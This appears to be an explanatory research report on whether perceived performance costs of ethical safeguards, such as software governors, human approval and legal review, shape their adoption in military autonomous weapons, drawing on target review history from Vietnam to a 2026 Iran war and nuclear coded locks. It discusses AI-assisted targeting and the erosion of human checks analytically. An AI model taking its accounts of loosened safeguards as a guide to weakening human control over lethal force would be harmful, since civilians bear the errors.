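# How the perceived performance costs of ethical constraints affect their adoption in military autonomous systems

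## What are ethical constraints on military autonomy, and what can they cost?

Armed forces limit what their weapons and software may do. Some limits come from the law of war, others from government policy or the companies that supply the software. A constraint is any such legal, ethical or policy rule. A safeguard is the mechanism that enforces it, such as software that blocks a shot or an officer who must approve one.

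A safeguard may slow a weapon down, make it pass over a target it could lawfully have hit, raise its price or delay its delivery. Whether armed forces reject safeguards because of these drawbacks is disputed, and so is how large the drawbacks are.

### The rules of attack

Most of the constraints derive from international humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules that govern how the parties to a war may fight. *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists its central rules on attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful military target, if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with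 the expected military gain. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, call off an attack that looks excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances allow. Commanders add rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how a force may use weapons in a given operation and are often stricter than the law.

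Machines have trouble applying these rules because so much depends on circumstances. Unlike a tank, which is a military objective by its nature, a hotel becomes one only while troops are using it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers, but trucks of the same shape carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder a rifle. Both sides of the proportionality comparison also change, since the number of civilians nearby depends on when and where the strike falls, and the value of destroying one more truck depends on how the battle is going.

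### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator watches and can stop also count, if they need no more input before they fire. The full definition appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

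The ICRC uses nearly the same definition and explains the mechanism. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or sound, the system compares the readings with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. By this definition, a land mine is a crude autonomous weapon, and a weapon does not need AI to qualify. The definition excludes drones that only steer themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and decision-support software, which recommends targets to a commander.

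Much of the technology is old, as former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. The Pentagon fielded the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's shipborne close-in guns in the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any human. Horowitz and Kahn treat autonomy as a spectrum and want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

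How autonomous weapons are defined can affect how many legal reviews states must conduct. On September 4, 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find and kill a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts spoke of components that were "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the older wording left out equipment with only a loose link to the weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The new wording might include sensors and analysis software merely because they can send data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to conduct a legal review of each. Sari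 is unsure whether the negotiators intended this.

According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. A rule that confined autonomous weapons to such targets would therefore not affect a ship's close-in gun, but it would substantially restrict a drone that hunts trucks. A constraint is binding if it changes what the system would otherwise have done. A non-binding constraint prevents no action, though the paperwork may still cost money.

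### Five kinds of safeguard

Some ethical constraints are software checks built into the system. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes the rule-based governor, a module that checks each plan against rules the designer wrote beforehand and allows or blocks it before the system acts. A related technique uses a list of states that must never occur, which lets the software report which item stopped an action. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which checks each proposed lethal action and blocks those that break the rules, is a check of this kind. A check can also refer the decision to a person. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a system that cannot keep an engagement within its commander's limits to break it off or get more input from the operator.

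Human approval comes in a strong and a weak form. A weapon with a person "in the loop" engages only after that person consents, while one with a person "on the loop" engages unless the supervisor stops it. The choice greatly affects performance. A close-in gun that needed consent for each shot would often fire too late to save the ship, which is a good reason to have a supervisor who can cancel an attack instead of one who must authorize it.

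Testing and legal review happen mostly before a weapon reaches the field. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates review into several processes. In a law-of-war review, which has been US policy since 1974, reviewers ask whether a force could lawfully use the weapon. In a separate review under the autonomy directive, senior officials ask whether the weapon meets Pentagon policy, before development and again before fielding. Test and evaluation then establishes what the weapon can do.

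The remaining safeguards, usage limits and refusals, come from suppliers. A usage limit is a contract term that forbids certain uses of the supplier's product. A refusal occurs when an AI model declines a request on grounds of safety or policy. A model may refuse a request that the contract permits, or comply with one that the contract forbids. Differences in terminology can also cause disputes. Horowitz and Kahn wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the difference between what the company's chief executive meant by "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's own term.

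### Five kinds of penalty, and who sees them

A safeguard's performance penalty is the performance lost by using it. Operators see delay, the seconds or minutes between spotting a target and being able to fire on it. Operators and their commanders also see the lawful targets that a safeguard makes them miss, which the commanders then have to fight later.

Procurement officials worry about price and late delivery. Software that learns from data makes delays worse, because a force benefits from retraining it on fresh data from the theater, and each retraining can change its behavior in ways that require new tests. Wood and Hamilton observe that this testing can take longer than the developer needs to build the next version. If review starts only when the product is otherwise ready, any defect reviewers find also means reworking every later version built on the faulty one. Wood and Hamilton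 propose placing legal and operational advisers inside the firms so that review runs alongside development.

Buyers dislike delay whatever its source. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The spokesperson was discussing the purchase of defenses against drones, not ethical safeguards, so the remark is evidence of little beyond a general impatience.

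Lost freedom of use is the hardest penalty to quantify. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to confine all others to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts of the UN text included the second restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. A naval commander might hardly notice these restrictions, but an army commander who expects to face infantry, or an enemy who uses requisitioned pickups, would lose whole categories of possible autonomous attack, including some that might never have been needed.

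Legislators see how much safeguards cost because they approve the budget, and they hear from officials who complain that safeguards limit how systems can be used. They can also impose safeguards on everyone else. When Horowitz and Kahn wrote about the Senate's draft of the annual US defense bill in October 2026, it contained dozens of pages of detailed rules on the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and AI.

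All of these people act on the perceived penalty, meaning how much they believe a safeguard reduces performance. An investigator finds the measured penalty by comparing the same system with and without the safeguard. Ordinary operations don't provide that comparison, since a unit in the field runs its system in only one of those two ways. The perceived penalty can be higher or lower than the measured one. An operator may overestimate the penalty after a few infuriating misses, having forgotten a hundred harmless stops. A trial on a quiet test range may underestimate it by leaving out the minutes that an approval step takes when the enemy is jamming the radio.

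### An invented example: 1,000 detections

An example with invented numbers shows how the gap can arise. Suppose a weapon detects 1,000 objects that match its target profile, of which 900 would be lawful to attack and 100 would not. Without a safeguard, the weapon strikes all 1,000. With a software check that stops 80 of the unlawful strikes and mistakenly stops 45 of the lawful ones, it makes 875 strikes, of which 855 are lawful and 20 are not.

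The 45 lawful strikes that the check wrongly stopped are easy to notice. An operator might see an enemy vehicle on the screen, watch the weapon hold its fire, and learn an hour later that the vehicle was shelling someone. The operator can report when and where this happened. The 80 correct stops leave no similar evidence, because when a truck carrying a family is spared, nobody follows it to find out who was inside. The 20 unlawful strikes that the check missed will also attract attention if anyone investigates them, and they count against it too. People are therefore more likely to learn of the check's errors, of either kind, than of its successes.

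An operator may also reasonably overestimate how many lawful targets the check stops. Of the 125 objects it stopped, 45 were lawful targets, which is 5 percent of all the lawful targets. An operator who knows from experience that nine detections in ten are lawful targets might assume the same share among the stops, and conclude that about 112 were mistakes. That estimate is too high because the check does not stop objects at random. A staff officer who only counts strikes would also overstate the loss, reporting a fall from 1,000 to 875, or 12.5 percent, because that count includes 80 strikes that would have been unlawful.

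The same weapon and check could also be used where only 500 of the 1,000 detections are lawful targets, perhaps in a town where both sides drive the same trucks as the residents. The check would still stop 80 percent of the unlawful strikes and 5 percent of the lawful ones.

| | 900 lawful, 100 unlawful | 500 lawful, 500 unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful strikes that the check stops | 80 | 400 |
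| Lawful strikes that it stops by mistake | 45 | 25 |
| Unlawful strikes that still happen | 20 | 100 |
| Unlawful strikes stopped per lawful target lost | 1.8 | 16 |

The ratio of unlawful strikes avoided to lawful targets lost has improved ninefold with identical software. In general, if *p* is the share of detections that are lawful targets, the ratio is 0.80 × (1 − *p*) to 0.05 × *p*, or 16 × (1 − *p*)/*p*. It reaches one to one when about 94 percent of detections are lawful. At 99 percent, which might describe a warship on an empty sea, the force gives up roughly six lawful targets for each unlawful strike it avoids. A sailor and a soldier could therefore both be right in holding opposite opinions of the same check, because the share of lawful targets differs between their settings.

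In practice, the town would probably confuse the software too, so its error rates would change. The ratio also counts all targets equally, though a lost lawful target may be a truck that the force can hit tomorrow or a missile on its way to the ship.

### Why a safeguard might go unused

An armed force may reject a safeguard because it does not work, regardless of how it affects performance. Nallur wrote in 2020 that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality, and that systems with rules fixed in advance cope badly with situations their designers did not foresee. Early governors were also slow, but he expected faster computers to fix that. Reducing a governor's performance penalty would not satisfy an officer who rejects it because it cannot judge proportionality.

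A military may also leave out a safeguard because no rule requires it. In November 2026, states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and others was enough to block the mandate. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Talks will continue in 2027 and 2028 on a text whose legal force the states have yet to decide. The general law of war and national directives apply in the meantime, but they often don't mention the particular safeguard an army leaves out.

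A government may also reject the aim of protecting civilians, but this is hard to establish. In Geneva, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Either government could want to protect civilians and still dislike the proposed instrument. Clearer evidence that a government rejects the aim would be its refusal of a safeguard that worked and had no drawbacks for it.

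The explanations also overlap. Russia argued in an earlier paper, which Jurist cites, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. That is close to an argument about cost, and where it prevails, nobody requires the safeguard. Separating the explanations requires cases in which only one factor changed. If a safeguard's cost falls while the law and the safeguard's reliability stay the same, and forces then adopt it, cost was probably what held them back. If they adopt it only under orders, with its cost unchanged, then the cost was bearable all along, though it may still explain why nobody adopted the safeguard voluntarily.

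## Has reviewing targets before a strike been treated as a handicap?

Target review is the set of legal, intelligence and civilian-harm checks that a force makes before it approves a strike. Officers complained about these checks decades before software helped choose targets, and governments loosened them several times in response. The officers could usually point to a real delay, but they could less often show what harm it had done, and hardly anyone counted the mistakes that quicker checks let through.

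### Presidents and allies as reviewers

During Operation Rolling Thunder, the US bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers picked many of the targets themselves, often over a Tuesday lunch at the White House. The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed targets, the Defense and State departments commented on them, and in the early months Johnson released them in weekly batches. He also restricted strikes around Hanoi and Haiphong and near the Chinese border. He worried mainly that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war, and sparing civilians was a secondary concern.

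American pilots in the Vietnam War had a fair grievance about Washington's control of targeting. In April 1965, reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first Soviet-built anti-aircraft missile site under construction near Hanoi, but Washington allowed no attack on such sites until after a missile had shot down an American fighter on July 24. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, later argued in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978) that civilian control of targeting had kept the United States from winning the air war. A Senate subcommittee sided with the officers in August 1967. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara responded that President Johnson had authorized 302 of the 359 targets the Joint Chiefs recommended, or 84 percent.

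Johnson released more targets after the hearings, and Richard Nixon gave commanders much more latitude in 1972. The 1972 bombing did hurt the North more, but by then the North was fighting with tanks and needed far more fuel and ammunition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looser review. The historian Mark Clodfelter, in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), doubts that giving commanders a free hand in 1965 would have changed the outcome. By his account, communist forces in the South needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from outside in 1967, which a handful of trucks could carry.

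In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. The campaign needed the continued support of all 19 member governments, and the American, British and French governments reviewed sensitive targets individually. Approval took longer for targets that worried officials more, and sometimes took days. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, later complained to the Senate that he would have gone for "the head of the snake" on the first night. The governments relented as the war went on, and NATO's target list grew from 169 to more than 900 by the end.

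This political attention did not prevent the worst targeting error of the war. On May 7, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but they misjudged its location from its street address and checked the result against databases that still had the embassy at its old site. Each later reviewer looked at the same wrong information. NATO then left central Belgrade alone for about two weeks, so this failed check probably delayed the air campaign more than many successful ones did. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that a later Pentagon manual on target development says careless work on targets can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions".

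### Collateral damage estimation, step by step

The US military has since turned much of the civilian-harm check into a routine called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs set it out in a 2009 instruction, revised in 2012. An analyst works through up to five levels and stops at the first that shows a low risk to civilians.

1. The analyst confirms that the target is what the force thinks it is and that the rules allow an attack on it, then checks it against a list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. The analyst draws a circle around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of a broad class of weapons. If the circle contains no civilians or civilian buildings, the estimate ends here.
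2. If it does contain them, the analyst considers the size of the target and whether a precision-guided weapon could hit it, which usually shrinks the circle.
3. The analyst picks a particular warhead and fuze, looks up its effects in a table, and draws the circle again.
4. The analyst refines the plan. A bomb that explodes underground throws fewer fragments, a different angle of attack sends them another way, and a concrete building next door protects its occupants better than a mud-brick one.
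5. If civilians are still at risk, the analyst estimates how many the strike will kill or injure, using tables of how many people occupy each type of building by day and by night.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final circle covers 300 square meters of an apartment building. If the table gives four people per 100 square meters at night, the circle contains 12 people, and if half of them would be hurt, the estimate is six. By day, with one person per 100 square meters, the estimate falls to one or two. The commander could therefore lower it by waiting until morning, if the target stays in place.

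The review is tiered, and only difficult cases go to the higher levels, so the time it takes varies. A lone bunker in the desert may pass the first level in minutes, while a building on a city block needs fresh imagery, a trained specialist and probably a senior officer's attention. For some years the review also used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the casualty estimate above which a commander had to ask a higher authority. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed the defense secretary's approval. The Pentagon dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018*. A fixed number has obvious moral drawbacks, since it can look like a permitted quota, but it let commanders know in advance when a strike would involve a delay.

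The estimate assumes that the weapon works and lands where it should, leaves out passers-by, and uses average population figures. Most importantly, it depends on level one being done correctly. The law professor Gregory McNeal, who studied the method, reported that mistaken identification accounted for about 70 percent of the cases in which pre-planned American strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan harmed civilians. Skipping levels four and five would save time without reducing these mistakes, and rushing level one would lead to more of them.

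### Fleeting targets after 2001

The complaint about delay became sharper once drones could watch a person in real time. In November 2001, six weeks into the war in Afghanistan, Air Force officers told the *Washington Post* that as many as ten times they had believed they had senior Taliban or al-Qaeda figures in their sights, but permission to fire had come too late. This is about the best evidence of a performance penalty in the history of target review, because the officers put a figure on the lost opportunities. However, the figure rests on what they believed at the time, and nobody could later establish how many of the targets were the right men.

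The Pentagon responded by delegating authority and speeding up the search. General John Jumper, soon to be the Air Force's chief of staff, had already set a goal of striking a target less than 10 minutes after finding it. Crews were close to that by the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On April 7, a bomber struck a building in Baghdad's Mansour district, where an informant had placed Saddam Hussein, about 12 minutes after its crew received the coordinates. Saddam was elsewhere, and Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, found that the bombs had killed 18 civilians. It counted 50 such strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, none of which killed its intended target.

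Those 50 strikes had quick approval and precise bombs, but every one missed the man it was meant to kill because the intelligence was poor. If the Afghan sightings of 2001 were no better, the slow approvals behind that year's ten lost chances may have saved the Air Force from embarrassing mistakes. But the cases differ, because a drone crew watching a convoy knows more than an analyst with a satellite phone signal, which might place the caller only to within a hundred meters.

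In 2008, Human Rights Watch found that planned air strikes in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians. Almost all the heavy civilian losses came from unplanned strikes, usually in support of troops under fire. One likely reason is the lack of time for review. Another is that these strikes happened during firefights, often in villages, where any bomb would have endangered civilians.

### The 2009 directive and the complaint that it endangered troops

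In May 2009, American aircraft bombed the village of Granai in western Afghanistan during a battle with the Taliban. American investigators estimated that at least 26 civilians had died, and the Afghan human rights commission put the number at 86. In July the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a tactical directive ordering leaders to restrict air attacks and artillery against houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. He warned against winning "tactical victories" while suffering "strategic defeats". Troops could still call for air support in self-defense when they had no other option. McChrystal acknowledged in the directive that the policy carried risks for them.

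The directive set no waiting time, but in practice an officer in a distant command post had to satisfy himself about who was in a compound before approving an airstrike. Soldiers under fire experienced this as delay or refusal. In the best-known case, on September 8, 2009, Taliban fighters ambushed Afghan troops and their American trainers in the village of Ganjgal. The Americans called repeatedly for artillery and did not get enough. Three Marines and a Navy medic died, and a wounded soldier died later. Many people blamed the new rules. Military investigators mainly blamed negligent officers in the command post, two of whom received reprimands. Both explanations could be partly right, since a hesitant officer is more likely to refuse a request when the commanding general has just asked for restraint.

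General David Petraeus took over in 2010 and revised the directive that August. He kept the emphasis on protecting civilians, stressed the right of self-defense, and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval. This last change suggests that part of the burden came from subordinate officers who had made the rule stricter than McChrystal wrote it, and soldiers in the field could hardly tell which level of command had refused a request.

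The United Nations attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. American military deaths roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, but so did the number of American troops in the country, and Washington sent many of them into Taliban strongholds. The annual totals are too crude to show whether the directive made troops more or less safe.

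### Did restraint pay?

McChrystal had a military reason for the directive as well as a moral one. If killing civilians creates new insurgents, a bomb that saves one patrol may endanger several others later. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, using incident records from both wars. The Afghan records covered about 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes between insurgents and international forces. They matched districts with similar past trends in violence, then compared them after international forces harmed civilians in one but not the other. Each such event led to about six more clashes on average, according to a summary by the broadcaster PRI (2013).

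Condra and colleagues found that the extra violence was local and slow to appear, which fits the explanation that relatives and neighbors of the victims gradually join the insurgents. Attacks should have risen at once if civilians had merely stopped passing tips to the coalition, and should have risen in other districts too if news of the deaths had spread as propaganda.

The study counted clashes, not troop deaths, and did not measure what troops lose when they hold their fire, so PRI goes too far in taking the result to mean that the safety of civilians and the safety of troops are not at odds. The civilian casualties were also not randomly assigned. Matching on past violence helps, but a district where commanders were about to start an offensive could have seen both more civilian deaths and more fighting, regardless of how the villagers felt.

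The effect may also be specific to Afghanistan. Condra and colleagues found no similar reaction in Iraq, and suggested that the limits on how much violence insurgents can produce differ between conflicts. Later work by two of them did find a similar reaction in Iraq. Shapiro (2014) explained in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* that Iraqis appeared to punish whichever side had killed civilians, with insurgent attacks rising after killings by coalition forces and falling after killings by insurgents. The political scientist Jason Lyall found the opposite in Chechnya. In a 2009 article, he compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less haphazardly with similar villages it had not shelled, and found that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 percent relative to the others.

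Even if the Afghan estimate is right, it doesn't settle what a platoon should do. Suppose that one air strike in ten on a compound harms civilians. Each strike would then lead to an average of 0.6 extra clashes later, somewhere in the district. Soldiers pinned behind a wall would reasonably accept that risk at once. The officer who has to hold the district next spring might prefer that they withdraw. A safeguard that saves lives overall can therefore look like a pure loss to the soldiers it puts at greater risk, because it benefits other soldiers, who never learn that it helped them.

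These results come from wars against insurgents, in which the local population's attitude matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence about an air campaign against a distant state, where American troops will not patrol the bombed areas afterwards.

### Twenty seconds per target

Software can now produce targets faster than people can check them. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, reported on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found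 about 90 percent correct, and approved the list for wide use.

The Israeli army disputed this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts examined each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check their account against the records, but there were six of them and they gave specific details.

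If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking each person's sex would have identified the women among them and almost nobody else. So for most names, human approval did not effectively limit the strikes, even though a person had technically approved each one.

A large army could have made time for a longer check, though this would have placed a serious demand on its intelligence service during a war. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for a team of 50. Even half an hour might not be enough to find an error, especially if the reviewer sees only the data that misled the software. A delay of weeks might also matter for some of the people on the list, though presumably less for a junior militant whom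 the army planned to bomb at home.

### The US civilian harm plan and its cuts

The American military was meanwhile trying to build up its review of targets. In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which built on work by his predecessors in the first Trump administration. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Austin wrote that the professionalism needed to prevent civilian harm also makes the US military effective.

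The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. It put specialists in the commands that run operations, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise them, and started a shared database of civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. By the deadline it had not fully met any of them. The reasons were partly administrative. Fifteen offices had difficulty finding qualified staff, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide who was responsible for what.

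In February 2025, however, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or severely cutting the center, and the Army also wanted to scrap the whole plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the cuts went ahead. The Army stopped paying for the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and one command had shed most of its specialists by March 2025. That spring, five current and former officials told The Intercept (2025) that the Pentagon was shrinking or closing the offices concerned. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and the civilian harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten to one.

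A belief that safeguards impair performance was clearly part of the motive. According to ProPublica, current and former staff said the department scrapped the mission as inconsistent with Hegseth's "lethality" doctrine, and Hegseth has repeatedly described guardrails as hindrances to combat forces. He also let commanders order strikes without higher approval. The Daily Herald reported that some military leaders had found the earlier approval layers slow and bureaucratic, but that commanders had welcomed the civilian harm specialists.

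An approval layer can delay a strike, but an adviser who already sits with the targeting team need not. Commanders seem to have objected to the approval layer and liked the advisers, yet the department cut both, so slowness doesn't explain the loss of the advisers well. It explains the end of the database even less well, since a record of past harm cannot delay anything. The department may have ended the database to save money or out of dislike for the mission itself.

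Several officials in the Joint Staff and the commands told the DoD Inspector General that cutting the specialists increased the risk to troops and to the success of missions. When a force misidentifies a target, it wastes the munition and takes staff away from their usual work to deal with the aftermath. Some of these officials may have been defending their own programs, and neither they nor those who called the safeguards a hindrance had measurements to support their view. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that the center still complied with the law because it had a full-time staff, and that its work should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

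The remaining staff built an AI assistant that analyzes information about civilians in an area of operations. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise it cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97 percent, which would reduce a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. That figure does not measure accuracy, and an exercise is easier than a war. Still, several more Army units then asked for the tool while the department's leaders were dismantling the program around it, which suggests that the time and labor of these assessments had been a real obstacle for those units.

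### The 2026 doctrine and the war in Iran

In April 2026, three months after issuing a new AI strategy, the Pentagon approved a revision of *Joint Targeting*, the publication that describes how the US armed forces choose and attack targets. It did not release the text, and Bloomberg revealed the change in June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. Under the earlier scheme, a human operator starts each action. The revision describes future systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs said that the change resulted from several years of work, and a defense official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

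*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post, quotes more of the document, including a stated aim to "increase the tempo of operations" and a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The quoted passages don't establish Wondrasek's conclusion that a human no longer always pulls the trigger. Software can initiate an action by beginning a search or putting a vehicle on a list for an officer to consider, and the officer may still have to approve the strike. How much the revision loosens review depends on which steps it covers.

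The inspector general's report shows that the Joint Staff had already added lessons on civilian harm to a September 2024 edition of the doctrine. Wondrasek dates this material later, to only weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian school. In May 2026 the Air Force added new requirements on civilian harm to its own targeting doctrine (U.S. Air Force, *Doctrine Quarterly*, 2026). The written rules were therefore becoming more demanding while the people meant to carry them out were leaving.

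The war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, put this system under pressure. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data and suggests targets, supported almost all of some 13,500 strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds while humans kept the final decision. It adds that in an earlier demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

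These figures describe the whole process or its output, so they are weak evidence of how long a person looked at each target. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and about 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to verify them was eroding. If 100 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 72 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and about 14 minutes at 5,000. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the opening day, so a moderately sized staff could have spent about an hour checking each one even then. Planners also normally prepare many of the opening targets well before a war.

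Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," CNN reported, and Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also describes human judgment as still central to targeting in Iran. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that the targeting may move faster than people can check it, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The critics' concern is compatible with human control, since a commander can decide on every strike and still know too little about most of them.

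The school was in Minab, and the American strike on it in February killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls it a human error, probably made worse by the cuts to civilian harm staff. If that is right, the same type of mistake led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999. A slower approval would have prevented the strike only if someone had used the time to get newer information about the building.

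The US military cannot say how typical Minab is. In May, Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that his command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. The abandoned database was meant to hold records of this kind. Without those records, the Pentagon can measure how many hours faster targeting saves but has no reliable count of the errors.

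## Which earlier weapon safeguards did armed forces accept, and which did they resist?

A commander in a hurry can shorten target review because it is a procedure. Other safeguards, such as a lock, a timer or a guidance kit, are part of the weapon. A force has to buy these and fight with them, so its orders and policy memos show fairly well what it was willing to accept.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

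By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Europe, many for use on its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles. American soldiers formally kept custody, but at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), chairman Chet Holifield called this "just a token custody". He worried about saboteurs, and about rebellious officers in an unstable allied country seizing a bomb.

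The remedy was the permissive action link, a coded switch that interrupts the circuits needed to arm the weapon. To unlock an early version, two custodians attached a decoder by cable, and each entered the half of a four-digit code that he knew. Small gears then turned for 30 seconds to two and a half minutes before the weapon would work.

The armed services opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a lock could make a weapon safer only by making it less ready to fire. At the hearing, their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, accepted locks on weapons that allies might get hold of, but he worried about locking weapons wholly in American hands. A nuclear explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, and troops waiting for a code would then be "disarmed in effect". Holifield shared this concern. He had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines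 to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, addressed the objection that coded locks would delay the use of nuclear weapons. He reasoned that troops presumably needed an order before they fired, and any channel that could carry the order could also carry the code. If so, the lock would add only a minute or two. This argument fails for units that might have to fire without an order, and President Dwight Eisenhower had authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. For such cases, Wiesner suggested that the government could release the codes to the American custodians in the field during an emergency, restoring the earlier state of readiness. This would have removed most of the performance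 penalty, but also much of the lock's protection, when both were greatest.

Kennedy signed the order on June 6, 1962. He chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which covered American as well as allied forces and was expected to cost about $23 million. Longer-range missiles and some bombs would get the coded switch. Other bombs would get only a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and the plan had no hardware for the tiny Davy Crockett missile.

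The generals had reasons besides the order to accept the locks. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, so anyone who wanted more weapons in Europe needed the locks. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) adds in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Army wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where a Soviet advance might overrun them, and that a locked weapon was much safer to leave there.

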